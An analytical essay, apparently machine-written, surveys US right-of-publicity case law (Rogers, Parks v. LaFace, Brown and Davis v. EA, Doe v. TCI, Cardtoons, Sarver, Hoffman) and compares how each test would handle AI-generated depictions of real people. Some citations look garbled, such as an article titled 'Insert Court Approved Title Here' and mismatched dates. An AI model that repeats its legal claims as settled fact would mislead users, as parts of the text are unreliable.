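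Judge Thomas Griesa agreed with the result but predicted that the line between explicit and implicit deception would prove "unsound and unworkable". He pointed out that nobody could seriously think Bette Davis had a role in the song, so its title was a poor example of an implicitly misleading one. His objection has more force for generated video than for titles, because many people will take a realistic clip as a record of something that happened, even though it contains no explicit claim that it is genuine.

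### Rosa Parks and the back of the bus

In 1998 the hip-hop group OutKast released the song "Rosa Parks". Its chorus includes the line "move to the back of the bus", an allusion to the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, where Parks became famous for refusing to give up her seat. In the rest of the song, OutKast boasts of being better than other performers. Parks sued, and her case reached the Sixth Circuit in the same year as the case over the Tiger Woods print.

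Judge John Holschuh (2003) wrote the court's opinion in *Parks v. LaFace Records*. According to *Insert Court Approved Title Here*, a law journal article about the case, the judges relied on a translation of the lyrics compiled from electronic dictionaries of rap slang. In this version, OutKast has returned with new music and is telling everyone to be quiet. The judges agreed that "move to the back of the bus" described the group's attitude toward its rivals. They held that this was not enough to justify the song's title without a trial, because reasonable people could conclude that the song had no connection to Parks. As Alvin Zhang (2024) recounts in *And the Two Shall Become One*, they overturned a lower court's ruling for the defendants and sent the case back, giving Parks a chance to prove her claim.

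The case is hard because the song alludes to Parks without being about her. *Ginger and Fred* is not about Ginger Rogers either, and the judges in her case had said that a title's relevance could be "oblique". The song's chorus is built on the most famous fact about Parks, so it is difficult to see how it has no relevance whatsoever to her name. The judges in Parks's case had a better reason to worry that people might buy the record expecting a song about her civil rights work. They would have done better to address that risk of misleading buyers directly than to decide whether the lyrics were related enough to their title.

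A model would have the same problem if it judged relevance strictly. Suppose a user asks for a song about a neighbor who refuses to sell his house, and wants it named after a tennis champion known for never giving up a point. The lyrics never mention the champion. A judge who followed *Parks* might doubt that the title was relevant, but hardly anyone would think the champion had written or approved the song, so the model has no good reason to refuse.

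### One game series, two results

The outcome of a lawsuit over a person's likeness can depend heavily on the type of claim. Jim Brown, one of the greatest professional football players, sued Electronic Arts for false endorsement because its *Madden NFL* video games included his likeness. In *Brown v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the Ninth Circuit applied the Rogers test and ruled against him.

William Hosford's *Breaking the Fourth Wall* (2025) explains the judges' reasoning. They held that the artistic relevance of a likeness only has to be "above zero". Brown argued that the company's commitment to realism counted against artistic relevance. The judges replied that realism was the game's central aim, so a realistic Brown was relevant to it. Brown also had a survey in which people said the company needed his permission. The judges answered that even a survey showing that people thought he endorsed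 the game would not settle the matter, because the company itself had to mislead them explicitly. It might have done that by falsely stating on the box that the players had given permission.

Three other retired players, Michael Davis, Vince Ferragamo and Billy Joe Dupree, sued over the same series but relied on the right of publicity. They complained that the company had copied them and, according to Justia's summary of the case, roughly 6,000 other former players on more than 100 historic teams. Courthouse News reported that the company had hoped to avoid license fees by changing the players slightly, in one case altering a man's weight by a few pounds. In *Davis v. Electronic Arts* (2015), the Ninth Circuit let the claim go ahead but did not issue a final judgment. It held that its earlier decision for the college quarterback Samuel Keller had already ruled out both the Rogers test and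 the transformative use test as defenses.

In Keller's case, the Ninth Circuit had declined to use the Rogers test for publicity claims. It reasoned that the test protects consumers from confusion, whereas the right of publicity protects a kind of property people have in their own identity. The results for Brown and Davis are therefore compatible, since a company can use a player's identity without paying him and without misleading anyone about whether he approved. They still put game makers in an awkward position, because the realism that helped Electronic Arts against Brown hurt it against Davis.

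Electronic Arts argued in *EA v. Davis* (2015), its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, that the transformative use test was too broad and unpredictable, and that the Rogers test should govern publicity claims instead. The company had an interest in favoring a test it had already passed, but its complaint about unpredictability was fair because judges had disagreed sharply over its college games.

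### Is relevance too easy to show?

The Third Circuit refused to apply the relatedness test to Ryan Hart's avatar, saying that doing so would "turn the right of publicity on its head". In Zhang's example, the test would stop a company from putting Hart, a football player, in a water polo game but would let it put him in a football game. A company would therefore be safer from liability the more closely it copied someone's career. The objection applies to almost any story about a real person, because a story about someone is related to them by definition.

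For biography, history and drama, this is mostly an advantage. Under the relatedness test, FX would have won Olivia de Havilland's case over *Feud* regardless of how much of the series depicted her, and a film with its subject in every shot would be equally safe. If the test required more than relevance, judges would be pushed toward deciding which true stories add enough. The objection is more persuasive when people pay largely for the likeness itself, as Hart and Keller argued they did. It is also persuasive for harms unrelated to relevance. The clip of the senator's invented resignation passes because it relates to her and isn't an advertisement, and a story about a former classmate would pass whether it was gentle or cruel.

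Relevance is also easy to manufacture. A two-line plot about a singer who takes diet pills would make the singer in the diet-pill clip relevant. The ban on disguised advertisements is harder to evade, because the clip still advertises the pill whatever the plot. Murray describes a 2008 case in which the Third Circuit likewise treated a documentary as commercial speech despite its form, and declined to apply the Rogers test. NFL Films had used thirteen seconds of the narrator John Facenda's voice in the documentary, which was about the making of a *Madden* game.

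A model can still treat irrelevance as a reason to look more closely. If a famous heart surgeon appears in a video about vitamin gummies and nothing in the story explains why, the surgeon is probably there to sell the gummies.

### A dog toy and deepfakes

VIP Products made a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels in the shape of a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. The toy's label replaced "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". Jack Daniel's sued for trademark infringement. The Ninth Circuit treated the toy as an expressive work and applied the Rogers test, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023).

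The justices held that the Rogers test does not apply when a company uses someone else's trademark as a brand for its own goods. A judge must then decide whether buyers are likely to be confused, as in an ordinary trademark case. A joke can still help the defendant, since people seldom think a company is mocking itself. The justices did not decide whether the test has merit in other settings, but they spoke approvingly of a ruling that had protected the pop song "Barbie Girl", whose makers had not used the doll's name to identify who made the record.

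The Ninth Circuit then stopped using the Rogers test to dismiss cases before considering whether buyers were confused. Murray reports that the legal database Westlaw now labels *Brown* as "abrogated", meaning it is no longer good authority. Brown might well lose again, because Electronic Arts did not use his name as the brand of its game, and judges have continued to apply the test when a name is not used as a brand. In September 2023, a New York federal judge used it to protect an episode of the television series *Better Call Saul* that featured a fictional tax business resembling a real one.

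Murray thinks the Supreme Court's ruling leaves room for many deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people, because their makers are not using them as brands. He expects legal trouble for deepfakes that are products themselves or that promote one. He compares these to MetaBirkins, digital collectibles that imitated Hermès handbags and whose seller lost before a jury. The ruling does not bind state courts in publicity cases, but Murray expects them to be unsympathetic to anyone who uses a person's face as a brand.

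He also observes that a deepfake may confuse people without confusing them as consumers. This seriously limits what trademark law can do about the senator's clip, because voters who believe it are mistaken about whether an event took place and aren't buying anything.

Hosford considers a new Indiana Jones film with an AI-generated young Harrison Ford, made without Ford's consent. Ford's face is plainly relevant to a series he has always starred in, but Hosford argues that trailers and posters showing it would explicitly mislead ticket buyers into thinking he took part. A poster that names Ford as the star would surely do so. It is less clear that his face alone would, because the judges in *Brown* wanted something explicit from the company. Still, a lifelike performance in a trailer is much better evidence that an actor took part than a first name in a title, and a judge could reasonably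 treat it as an explicit claim.

### A proposal to merge the tests

Zhang, then a law student, proposes that courts use both the relatedness and transformative use tests for publicity claims. Under this "dual harm approach", a judge would first ask how the defendant benefits from the likeness. If the likeness works like a brand name, suggesting who stands behind the product, the harm is deception, and the judge applies the relatedness test. If the likeness makes the product itself better, as Hart's made a football game more realistic, the harm is taking something valuable without paying, and the judge applies the transformative use test. A defendant who benefits in both ways must pass both tests.

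Zhang's main reason for using both tests is that each misses a harm the other can catch. OutKast's lyrics were entirely original, so the song would pass the transformative use test however misleading its title was. Electronic Arts' game would pass the relatedness test however much of Hart's likeness it used. Zhang also imagines a trailer with an AI-generated Margot Robbie on a yacht. A notice that the scene is artificial would prevent deception, but her fans might buy tickets just to look at her. Zhang would therefore require the producer both to alter her likeness and to avoid misleading the audience.

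Separating deception from unpaid use is sensible, but the relatedness test detects deception poorly. A convincing fake interview in which Robbie discusses her career would pass the test, because it is related to her and doesn't have to advertise anything. The trademark test's condition about misleading people would suit Zhang's purpose better. Zhang also counts Johnny Carson's suit over portable toilets as a case of deception, though it involved little confusion.

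Zhang would also skip the deception question for parodies, because their humor lies in the difference from the original. But Murray cites a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" that left some survey respondents unsure whether it was a real beer. A photorealistic parody video could mislead many more. Moreover, most famous faces both suggest approval and make a product more attractive, so most works would have to pass both tests. That would revive the disputes over whether accurate films and games are transformative. The scheme also does not address humiliation, which can occur without deception or profit.

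### Art can still mislead

In *Rogers*, the trial judge decided that Fellini's title was artistic expression and so saw no need to ask whether it misled anyone. The appeals judges agreed that it was art but considered separately what it would lead people to believe. The most useful lesson of *Rogers* for a model is to keep these two questions separate. A user's script about the senator may be real satire with a point to make about ambition, and the finished clip may still convince people that she has resigned.

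A model should act on implied deception too, even though the *Rogers* test requires the deception to be explicit. The judges in *Rogers* tolerated some confusion because the worst likely result was a disappointed moviegoer, and because a ruling for Rogers could have forced Fellini to give up his title, whereas a model can often remove a false impression without losing the joke. A model should also be stricter where a false belief would do more damage. Little harm follows if 14 percent of an audience wrongly thinks a dancer helped with a film, but an election result might change if 14 percent of voters believe that morning that a candidate has withdrawn.

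Whether anyone is misled also depends on the likely audience. A birthday song in a famous singer's voice deceives nobody at a party where everyone knows how the host made it. If the host posts the recording and calls it the singer's new single, that is impersonation, which means presenting content so that its audience believes the real person made, said or approved it. The model therefore has to consider what a stranger would think if they heard the recording without explanation.

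A notice that a depiction is fictional may not be enough. The distributors of *Ginger and Fred* said that their advertisements had described the film as fictional, but the judges did not decide whether such a notice could make up for a deceptive title. Captions can also disappear when a clip is reposted, whereas the absurdity of the lighthouse resignation is part of the clip itself. Asking whether anyone is misled does not help, however, with the picture of an office worker as a pig at a trough, because everyone at the staff party will recognize it as a joke.

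## Tests of purpose, balancing and strict scrutiny

Missouri's highest court rejected both the transformative use test and the relatedness test in a case about a comic book villain. In Todd McFarlane's series *Spawn*, Anthony "Tony Twist" Twistelli is a Mafia boss who kills people and abducts children. The real Tony Twist played professional hockey in Quebec and St. Louis as an "enforcer", whose job was to protect his team's scorers by fighting opponents. The player looked nothing like the villain, but McFarlane told readers in the comic's letters column that he had named the character after him, and promised them more hockey names.

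Twist found out in 1997 and sued. At the trial he showed that McFarlane had marketed *Spawn* to hockey fans with pucks and jerseys, and had handed out *Spawn* products at a minor league game. A former executive of a sports nutrition company testified that the company had withdrawn a $100,000 endorsement offer after learning of the villain. The jury awarded Twist $24.5 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict.

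In *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003), the Missouri Supreme Court revived Twist's claim and adopted the predominant purpose test, which the lawyer Mark Lee had proposed in a law journal. Under this test, a work loses its protection if its main purpose is to exploit a person's commercial value rather than to make an expressive comment, even if it has some expressive content. Kruse (2004), in *Missouri's Interfacing of the First Amendment and the Right of Publicity*, explains that the judges thought the other tests defeated a claim whenever a use was expressive in any way, however commercial it was. That criticism was unfair to California's test, under which Gary Saderup lost although California's judges agreed that his drawing of the Three Stooges was speech.

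The Missouri judges accepted that the name worked as a metaphor for a tough guy. But McFarlane's side had conceded that the villain did not parody Twist or comment on him. The judges concluded that the name had very little literary value compared with its commercial value, and called its use "predominantly a ploy to sell comic books and related products". They sent the case back for a new trial because of a mistake in the jury instructions.

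The second jury awarded $15 million against McFarlane and his production company, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the award in *Doe v. McFarlane* (2006). McFarlane had argued that Twist was an obscure player with no endorsement deals when the character first appeared, and had presented literary experts who saw artistic value in the name. The appeals judges said he had misunderstood the test. Under it, a judge only has to decide whether the speaker was exploiting the person or commenting on him, and does not have to compare the price of a name with its literary merit. McFarlane's company was in bankruptcy by then, and Twist accepted $5 million to end the case (Spurgeon, 2007, *Tony Twist Accepts $5M Settlement*).

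### Which purpose comes first?

Ryan Hart, the college quarterback, asked the Third Circuit to apply Missouri's test to *NCAA Football*. He argued that the game would have been just as expressive without his likeness, so the likeness added only commercial value. The judges called the test "subjective at best, arbitrary at worst", and said it would require them to be both impartial jurists and art critics. They did not want to measure how much each part of a work contributed to its expression. Their own method has some of the same weakness, because they examined Hart's avatar separately and set aside the creative work in the rest of the game.

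Kruse raises a more practical objection, that many professional artists make sincere pictures of athletes and film stars that they also intend to sell. Rick Rush's print of Tiger Woods was both a tribute and a product, and it is hard to say which purpose was the main one. The test also produces odd differences between states. In the year that Twist won his appeal, the Winter brothers lost theirs in California, although DC Comics had copied their looks as well as playing on their names. Kruse thinks a California court would probably have rejected Twist's claim too. Few judges have followed Missouri, and *The Right of Publicity in Missouri*, by the law firm Lewis Rice, describes the ruling as "widely discredited".

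To apply this test, a model would need to know why the user wants a particular person in the work. Twist's lawyers had McFarlane's published letters, a magazine interview, the merchandise and his testimony in court. A model usually has only what the user tells it. A novelist who asks for a gangster with a hockey player's name may like the sound of the name or may hope to attract hockey fans, and the chapter will read the same either way. Asking would not help much, since a user can lie. OpenAI also discourages its models from questioning users about their intent just to decide whether to refuse. Sometimes the output reveals the purpose, as when the clip of a singer praising a diet pill ends with a price and a link.

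The test is also poorly suited to harm unrelated to sales. If someone makes the clip of the senator's invented resignation to mislead voters and posts it for free, the purpose is political, and a judge who looked only for exploitation of her commercial value would find none.

### Baseball cards and fantasy teams

Ad hoc balancing means weighing the value of the speech against the harm to the person in each case. In the early 1990s, the company Cardtoons designed a set of 130 trading cards that made fun of baseball, mostly through caricatures of active players. Barry Bonds, then the highest-paid player, became "Treasury Bonds", who tips a bat boy for a golden bat. Rickey Henderson became "Egotisticky Henderson", who accepts an award from himself at a banquet of his own fan club. Most cards carried a notice that they were parodies and that the players' union had not licensed them.

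The union, which earned more than 70 percent of its licensing revenue from trading cards, threatened to sue. Cardtoons' printer then refused to print the set until a court approved it, so Cardtoons went to court. In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), the Tenth Circuit found that the cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute, which made exceptions for news and some incidental uses but not for parody. The court then weighed the company's right to speak against the players' right to profit from their identities, and ruled for the company.

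The union had argued that Cardtoons could make fun of baseball with generic players or print its caricatures in a newspaper instead. The judges answered that the cards mocked particular people, and that the format was part of the joke because baseball cards normally celebrate players. They also noted the irony of a union demanding the profits from cards that mocked its members' greed.

Eleven years later, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit used the same approach in *C.B.C. Distribution v. Major League Baseball Advanced Media*. C.B.C. sold fantasy baseball games, in which fans assemble imaginary teams of real players and score points from the players' statistics. It asked the court to declare that it could use the names and statistics without a license, and it won. The Third Circuit's opinion in Hart's case describes what the judges weighed, as does *Can the Right of Publicity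 Be Squared with New York Times* (2015), an article in the bar association magazine Communications Lawyer.

| Case | For the speech | For the players | Why the players' side weighed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cardtoons* | Parody is valuable criticism, and celebrities give the public a shared way to discuss ideas | The right to profit from their identities | Most celebrities are already well paid, so publicity rights add little incentive to achieve |
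| *C.B.C.* | The public has a substantial interest in facts about athletic performance | The right to profit from their names and records | Players earn high salaries and can earn more from endorsements |

Both results seem right, because neither company's customers got the players' labor for free the way viewers of Hugo Zacchini's cannonball act got his. The reasoning about pay is less secure. The Third Circuit refused to apply it to Hart because college athletes at the time could not earn money from their fame, and few of them went on to professional careers. Hart was never drafted. If courts consider pay, a judge may have to allow a use of a star's name but forbid the same use of a student's.

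The judges in *C.B.C.* also gave no weight to hurt feelings. Filewrapper's *Eighth Circuit* (2007) reports that they quoted the Tenth Circuit's view that publicity rights protect "against the loss of financial gain, not mental anguish". That limit made sense for a dispute about batting averages, but a model that adopted it would ignore the feelings of the office worker whose colleague wants a picture of him as a pig at a trough.

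According to Mondaq's *First Amendment Rights Trump Publicity Rights*, the claim in *C.B.C.* arose under Missouri law, so the fantasy company won under the same state's law that McFarlane had lost under. C.B.C. might well have lost under the predominant purpose test, since its game made no comment on anyone and customers paid for it because it used real players. The two courts could differ because federal judges must follow a state's highest court on state law but not on the First Amendment. A Missouri publisher could therefore face different rules in state and federal court.

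A model that balanced interests would need to estimate the value of a depiction and the harm it might do. For the senator's clip, it would have to consider how many people might see it, how many would believe it, whether an election was near and how quickly she could correct the record. It could make only rough guesses about most of these factors. Still, balancing is the only one of these tests that can weigh them all, along with the humiliation of a private person if the developer chooses to count that.

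Balancing has the drawback that no rule sets how much each interest counts. *Communications Lawyer* asks how the fantasy company could have predicted that judges would value talk about sports statistics so highly. Users would find a model's decisions just as hard to predict, and small changes in wording might change the answer. Users could also influence the weighing by claiming a worthy purpose, such as a class on misinformation, because a model cannot check whether the claim is true.

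### A soldier and a war film

Strict scrutiny is the most demanding form of constitutional review. A speech restriction passes only if the government has an exceptionally good reason for it (a "compelling interest") and restricts no more speech than it needs to ("narrow tailoring"). The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a right-of-publicity claim in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016).

Jeffrey Sarver, a US Army sergeant, disposed of bombs in Iraq. The journalist Mark Boal spent time with his unit in 2004, wrote a magazine article about him and later the screenplay for *The Hurt Locker*. Sarver sued the filmmakers, saying they had modeled the main character on him without his consent.

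The judges ruled against him under strict scrutiny rather than the transformative use test. They reasoned that applying California's publicity law to the film would restrict speech because of its content, so the law had to survive strict scrutiny, and it failed because they saw no compelling reason to give Sarver a claim. In earlier cases, they said, the state had been protecting the economic value that people had built up in a performance or a marketable identity. Sarver had built up neither. He said himself that he had never sought public attention, and the state did not need to give him a financial incentive to live as he had.

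This reasoning protects speech about an unknown soldier more firmly than speech about celebrities. Three years earlier the same court had let the quarterback Samuel Keller pursue his claim over a video game, and before that it had let Paris Hilton pursue hers over a birthday card. Neither had to show that the law served a compelling interest. Defamation law instead gives more protection to speech about public figures (people whose office or fame makes them a subject of public discussion). They must prove more than private people, partly because they have chosen a life that invites comment.

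The oddity comes from treating the right of publicity as purely a matter of money. Post and Rothman point out that in most states the right also protects personal interests, and those are the ones a private person is most likely to have. The result in *Sarver* is still easy to defend, because if every soldier could veto a film that drew on his service, few people could make honest films about war. But that argument depends on the importance of the subject, not on Sarver's obscurity, and would apply equally to a famous general.

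Courts use strict scrutiny to judge a government's reasons for restricting speech, so a model cannot apply it in the same way. A company has its own reasons, such as protecting its reputation and the people depicted, but courts have no constitutional ranking for them. A model that copied the reasoning in *Sarver* would also depict most freely the people least able to defend themselves. A user's neighbor, for example, has no publicist, and a false story may be the only thing strangers ever read about him.

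The requirement of narrow tailoring is more useful. Under it, the model would identify the harm it is trying to prevent and then look for the response that addresses that harm while restricting the user least. With the senator's clip, the harm is that voters may believe she has resigned. Drawing the scene as a cartoon prevents most of that harm and keeps the satire, so a refusal would restrict more than necessary. The model needs to know which changes the user can accept, and it can find out by offering some.

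### Knowing falsehood

Dustin Hoffman sued over the magazine picture that put his head on another man's body in a dress. In *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), the Ninth Circuit decided the case on what the magazine had intended readers to believe, using the "actual malice" standard from defamation law. A speaker acts with actual malice, even without spite, by publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for the truth, which usually means despite serious doubts about it. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for public officials who sue over criticism, and later extended it to public figures, including, in *Hustler v. Falwell*, those who sue over the distress a parody causes.

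*Right of Publicity* (Koo, 2006) describes how the Ninth Circuit ruled on a magazine's picture of Hoffman in a dress. The judges first decided that the picture was not commercial speech. It helped sell the magazine, but they could not separate the commercial part from the fashion photography, humor and comment on classic films. Hoffman therefore had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the magazine intended readers to think they were seeing his body in the dress. Misleading them by accident was not enough, and Hoffman lost.

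*Communications Lawyer* argues that courts should extend this approach to publicity claims in general, so that people could recover only if the publicity was provably false and the tort's other requirements were met. It points out that if the head of Electronic Arts had falsely accused one of the retired football players of murder, the player would have had to prove that the executive knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it. Yet the players could sue over an accurate and flattering likeness without proving any falsehood. It also cites a case in which a Florida newspaper published a rape victim's name, which state law prohibited. She testified that a man had phoned her mother and threatened to rape her again, and that she had been forced to move, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the newspaper. It is hard to explain why Hilton's interest in a joke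 birthday card should count for more than hers.

The proposal would also make results more predictable, because judges are used to deciding whether a statement is false and would not have to judge artistic value. But it conflicts with *Zacchini*, in which the Supreme Court let the performer sue even though the news broadcast of his cannonball act was entirely accurate. An earlier privacy case had required knowing falsehood, but the Court distinguished it because Zacchini was complaining about lost income. *Communications Lawyer* replies that his case was unusual because the station had broadcast his whole act.

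Speakers also face different risks. The actual malice standard gives reporters room for honest mistakes, since a newspaper that had to guarantee every fact would print less. A game company that scans thousands of athletes does so deliberately, and it can usually pay them. Paying for permission is a weaker solution for satirists and biographers, because their subjects could refuse at any price.

Koo argues that the standard is too easy to satisfy, because a company could put a disclaimer on any product or advertisement and nobody could then prove that the company meant to deceive. This overstates the problem for advertisements, because the judges in *Hoffman* applied the standard only after deciding that the picture was not an advertisement. The criticism is fair for other works. A studio could sell an album in a cloned voice, with "not the real singer" printed on the cover, and the singer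 would have no claim under a rule that required falsehood.

A model could apply parts of this approach well. It can generally identify an invented event, because the user has asked it to invent one, and it can check a draft for signs that viewers will take the event as real. It has no access to the user's state of mind, on which the legal standard depends, but this matters less for a model than for a court. Judges ask about intent because they are deciding whether to hold someone liable for speech that has already appeared. Voters who believe the senator has resigned are just as mistaken if the clip's maker sincerely thought everyone would get the joke. The model can make the clip less likely to mislead them, for example by putting a lighthouse in the background, without accusing anyone of lying.

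## How the tests compare on the same requests

A developer choosing among these tests needs to know how they perform on many kinds of request, which no single lawsuit can show. Three criteria help with the comparison, and a developer could measure each of them:

- *Predictability* means that two careful judges reach the same answer. The developer can give several trained reviewers the same requests, keep them from conferring, and count how often any two of them agree.
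- *Speech protection* means that the test rarely blocks lawful expression. The developer can collect requests that no American court would be likely to punish, and count how many the test rejects.
- *Resistance to manipulation* means that the answer does not change when only the stated purpose or the decoration changes. The developer can write several versions of each request, with new excuses and scenery but the same harmful content, and count how often the answer changes.

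A model that approved every request would score perfectly on all three criteria, because its answers would be predictable, it would block nothing, and rewording a request would never change the result. A fair comparison therefore also has to include the harms each test would allow.

### Eight requests

In this comparison, the president in the first two requests is in office and has never been arrested. The love song has new words and a new melody, and the user plans to sell it online. The senator's bribe is invented, and the story is plainly fiction. Neither the athlete nor the actor has given permission, and the user will sell the T-shirt. The civil rights leader's dialogue is for a play, and the caricature shows the office worker as a pig at a trough.

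In the table, "protected" means the person depicted would probably lose a lawsuit under that test. The Rogers column covers only claims of false endorsement. "Split" means the whole-work version of the transformative use test protects the depiction and the identity version does not. A dagger (†) marks an answer that follows from a decided case, and the other answers are inferences from the tests' wording and reasoning.

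| Request | Transformative use | Relatedness | Rogers | Predominant purpose | Balancing | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President as a toddler, cartoon | Protected† | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected† | Protected |
| President under arrest, photorealistic | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Love song in a singer's cloned voice | Split | Unclear | Protected | Not protected | Unclear | Unclear |
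| Story of a senator's bribe | Protected† | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Unclear | Protected† |
| Athlete in a betting advertisement | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Plain portrait of an actor on a T-shirt | Not protected† | Unclear | Protected | Not protected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Invented dialogue for a dead civil rights leader | Protected† | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
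| Caricature of a colleague | Protected† | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unclear | Protected |

Only seven of the 48 answers follow from a decided case. The ruling on the half-worm brothers covers both caricatures, and the Three Stooges ruling covers the T-shirt. The Noriega and De Havilland rulings both protect the bribe story, and the De Havilland ruling also protects the invented dialogue. Under balancing, the parody baseball card case is a good precedent for the toddler request. Under strict scrutiny, the nearest precedent for the bribe story is *Sarver*, the case about the bomb disposal sergeant. Post and Rothman read *Sarver* as applying only to non-celebrities, so most of the strict scrutiny column assumes that judges would extend it.

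The table has no column for the knowing-falsehood standard because the result depends on what the speaker knew. Judges also disagree about whether the standard applies to publicity claims. The Third Circuit describes a case in which another appeals court used it to protect a novel based on events in the life of an undercover narcotics officer, but also cites a Supreme Court statement that the standard does not apply to the right of publicity.

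All six tests give the same answer on the toddler, the advertisement and the invented dialogue. Their answers conflict only on the song and the T-shirt, where the main dispute is about money. No test clearly rules out the arrest picture or the caricature of the colleague, though the picture could mislead a country and the caricature could humiliate someone at work.

### Where the answers come from

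The tests differ most on the love song. It satisfies the whole-work version because its words and music are new. It fails the identity version, as No Doubt's avatars did, because it uses the singer's voice to do what made the singer famous. Under the relatedness test, one judge could find that a love song has nothing to do with this particular singer, as the judges in Rosa Parks's case thought possible of OutKast's song. Another could find that a singer is as relevant to a song as a quarterback is to a football game. The song fails the predominant purpose test because the user is selling the voice and not commenting on the singer. The Rogers test protects the song as long as the user does not credit it to the singer.

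*Transformative Variations* (Bunker and Erickson, 2019) identifies three ways copyright judges interpret the word "transformative." Some want the new work to comment on the original, some want enough artistic change, and some want a different purpose. If judges used these readings in publicity cases, the song would fail the first because it doesn't comment on the singer. It would probably pass the second, and it would fail the third because people would listen to it for the same reasons they listen to the singer's own records.

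The outcome for the T-shirt is nearly as uncertain outside California. A portrait of an actor is obviously related to the actor, but a judge might treat the shirt as merchandise and refuse to apply a test meant for films and books. Under balancing, the judge would have to weigh a fan's pleasure in wearing the picture against the actor's lost license fee, and past cases don't establish how much weight each should get.

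The arrest picture easily passes four tests. The invented arrest counts as a creative addition. The picture is about the president and advertises nothing. It contains no explicit statement that it is genuine, and its purpose is political, not commercial. Only balancing and strict scrutiny give a judge much reason to consider how many people would believe it. Post and Rothman suggest that if courts applied strict scrutiny to every publicity claim, claims about confusion would be the most likely to survive.

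Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, argue that the usual protections for expressive works are too broad for realistic replicas. A convincing fake can compete with the person for work or "hijack" their record of behavior, as when a fake video shows Taylor Swift promoting rifles after she has spoken against them. Tushnet (2015), in *A Mask That Eats into the Face*, worries more that courts restrict pictures too readily. Tushnet argues that if a biographer doesn't need a celebrity's consent, neither should a comic artist or a game programmer. That argument is persuasive for the toddler cartoon, which is as plainly an opinion as a written sketch would be. It is weaker for the arrest picture, because people treat photographs as evidence more than they do drawings or text.

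The story about the senator's bribe is safe under most tests because it is fiction about a politician. It is doubtful under the predominant purpose test because the result depends on why the user chose the senator, which a reader might not be able to tell from the story. The user should win if the story comments on the senator's record, but the case starts to resemble Tony Twist's if the user needed a name for a crook and picked a famous one to sell more copies.

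The betting advertisement is the easiest of the eight. Preminger and Kugler note that commercial uses "nearly always" lead to liability, and judges seldom need any of these tests to reach that result. The question becomes much harder with a small change, as in a suit that a unit of the baseball players' union brought against the betting companies DraftKings and bet365 over their use of players' names and images. The companies replied that an exception for news reporting and the First Amendment protected them (ArentFox Schiff, *The High Stakes of NILs*). In March 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let the claim against DraftKings continue, holding that it was too early to decide whether a public interest exception covered the photographs (Bloomberg Tax, *DraftKings Fails to Escape MLB Players Union NIL Lawsuit*, 2025). The union and DraftKings settled before a final decision (Bloomberg Law,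 *MLB Players’ Union, DraftKings Settle Publicity Rights Lawsuit*, 2026).

Indiana's highest court had been more favorable to fantasy sports companies, holding that their use of athletes' names, images and statistics resembled newspapers' publication of the same information, according to Taft's *Indiana Supreme Court*. The law is therefore disputed when a model is asked for a player's photograph beside the odds on tonight's game, but not when it is asked to show the player happily placing a bet.

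The six tests agree on the dead civil rights leader, but the law behind them varies by state. The right of publicity ends at death in some states, while in others heirs can enforce it for years. Post and Rothman cite a ruling that enforced Jimi Hendrix's rights under Washington law, which lets estates sue even if the state where the person lived gives them no such right. In every state, the main risk of the request is that someone copies a line from the play and circulates it as a real quotation.

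Five tests protect the caricature of the colleague as a pig at the trough, and balancing protects it too if the judge counts only financial loss. Post and Rothman mention a rarely used category that might help the colleague: speech about purely private matters in a form normally used for public discussion. They say it comes up mostly in claims about dignity and doesn't fit neatly into any of their three kinds of communication. So even their scheme, which gives dignity the most weight, gives no clear answer about the caricature.

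### How often judges agree

Post and Rothman collected pairs of rulings in which courts reached opposite results about the same medium. The last column of the table gives a likely reason for each difference, inferred from the rulings.

| Medium | The speaker won | The person depicted won or could continue the suit | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Noriega in *Call of Duty* | College football players | Two versions of one test |
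| News | An item in a Colorado newsletter | Zacchini's cannonball act | Different facts |
| Posters | A star quarterback; a comedian | Elvis Presley memorial posters; a model | Unclear, since New York courts ruled both ways |
| Board and card games | Buzz Aldrin trading card | Board game about Howard Hughes | Different courts, 38 years apart |
| Prints | Tiger Woods at the Masters | The Three Stooges | Disagreement over how much a setting counts |
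| Comic books | The half-worm brothers | Tony Twist | Different tests |
| Merchandise | Rosa Parks plaque | Martin Luther King Jr. busts | Different states |
| Television dramas | *Feud* | A Lifetime docudrama | Different states |

These pairs do not give a rate of disagreement, because Post and Rothman chose them to illustrate conflict. Some of the pairs are also compatible, since broadcasting a whole circus act is quite different from mentioning someone's name in a newsletter. Higher courts later reversed the Presley decision and upheld the Parks decision for other reasons. The video game pair is the most troubling, because both courts applied California's test.

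Eight federal judges split five to three in the college football litigation. As a rough measure of agreement, two judges picked from that group would agree in 13 of the 28 possible pairings, or 46 percent of the time. The dispute was unusually hard, so the figure is a poor guide to easy requests such as the toddler. But these were experienced judges with full briefs and plenty of time, and they all accepted the same test. The dissenting judge in the Third Circuit said that he and his colleagues "take the same road but read the signs differently".

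Bunker and Erickson quote the legal scholar J. Thomas McCarthy, who called the test "subjective in application, unpredictable in outcome, and fraught with ambiguity". Ironically, the federal judge Pierre Leval had proposed the copyright idea of transformative use in 1990 to make rulings more consistent. Bunker and Erickson think the confusion matters more in publicity cases. Someone accused of copying a song can fail to show transformation and still win on another fair use factor. In California publicity cases, they argue, constitutional protection depends on transformation alone, so a disagreement over that concept can decide the case.

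A count of copyright rulings supports part of this argument. Asay (2022), in *Empirically Assessing Copyright Law*, studied 417 opinions from 1991 to 2017 that ruled on fair use. Judges used the concept of transformative use in about 70 percent of them, and the side that won on that question usually won the case. But the study does not show that anyone could have predicted how a judge would rule on transformative use, and publicity cases may differ from copyright cases.

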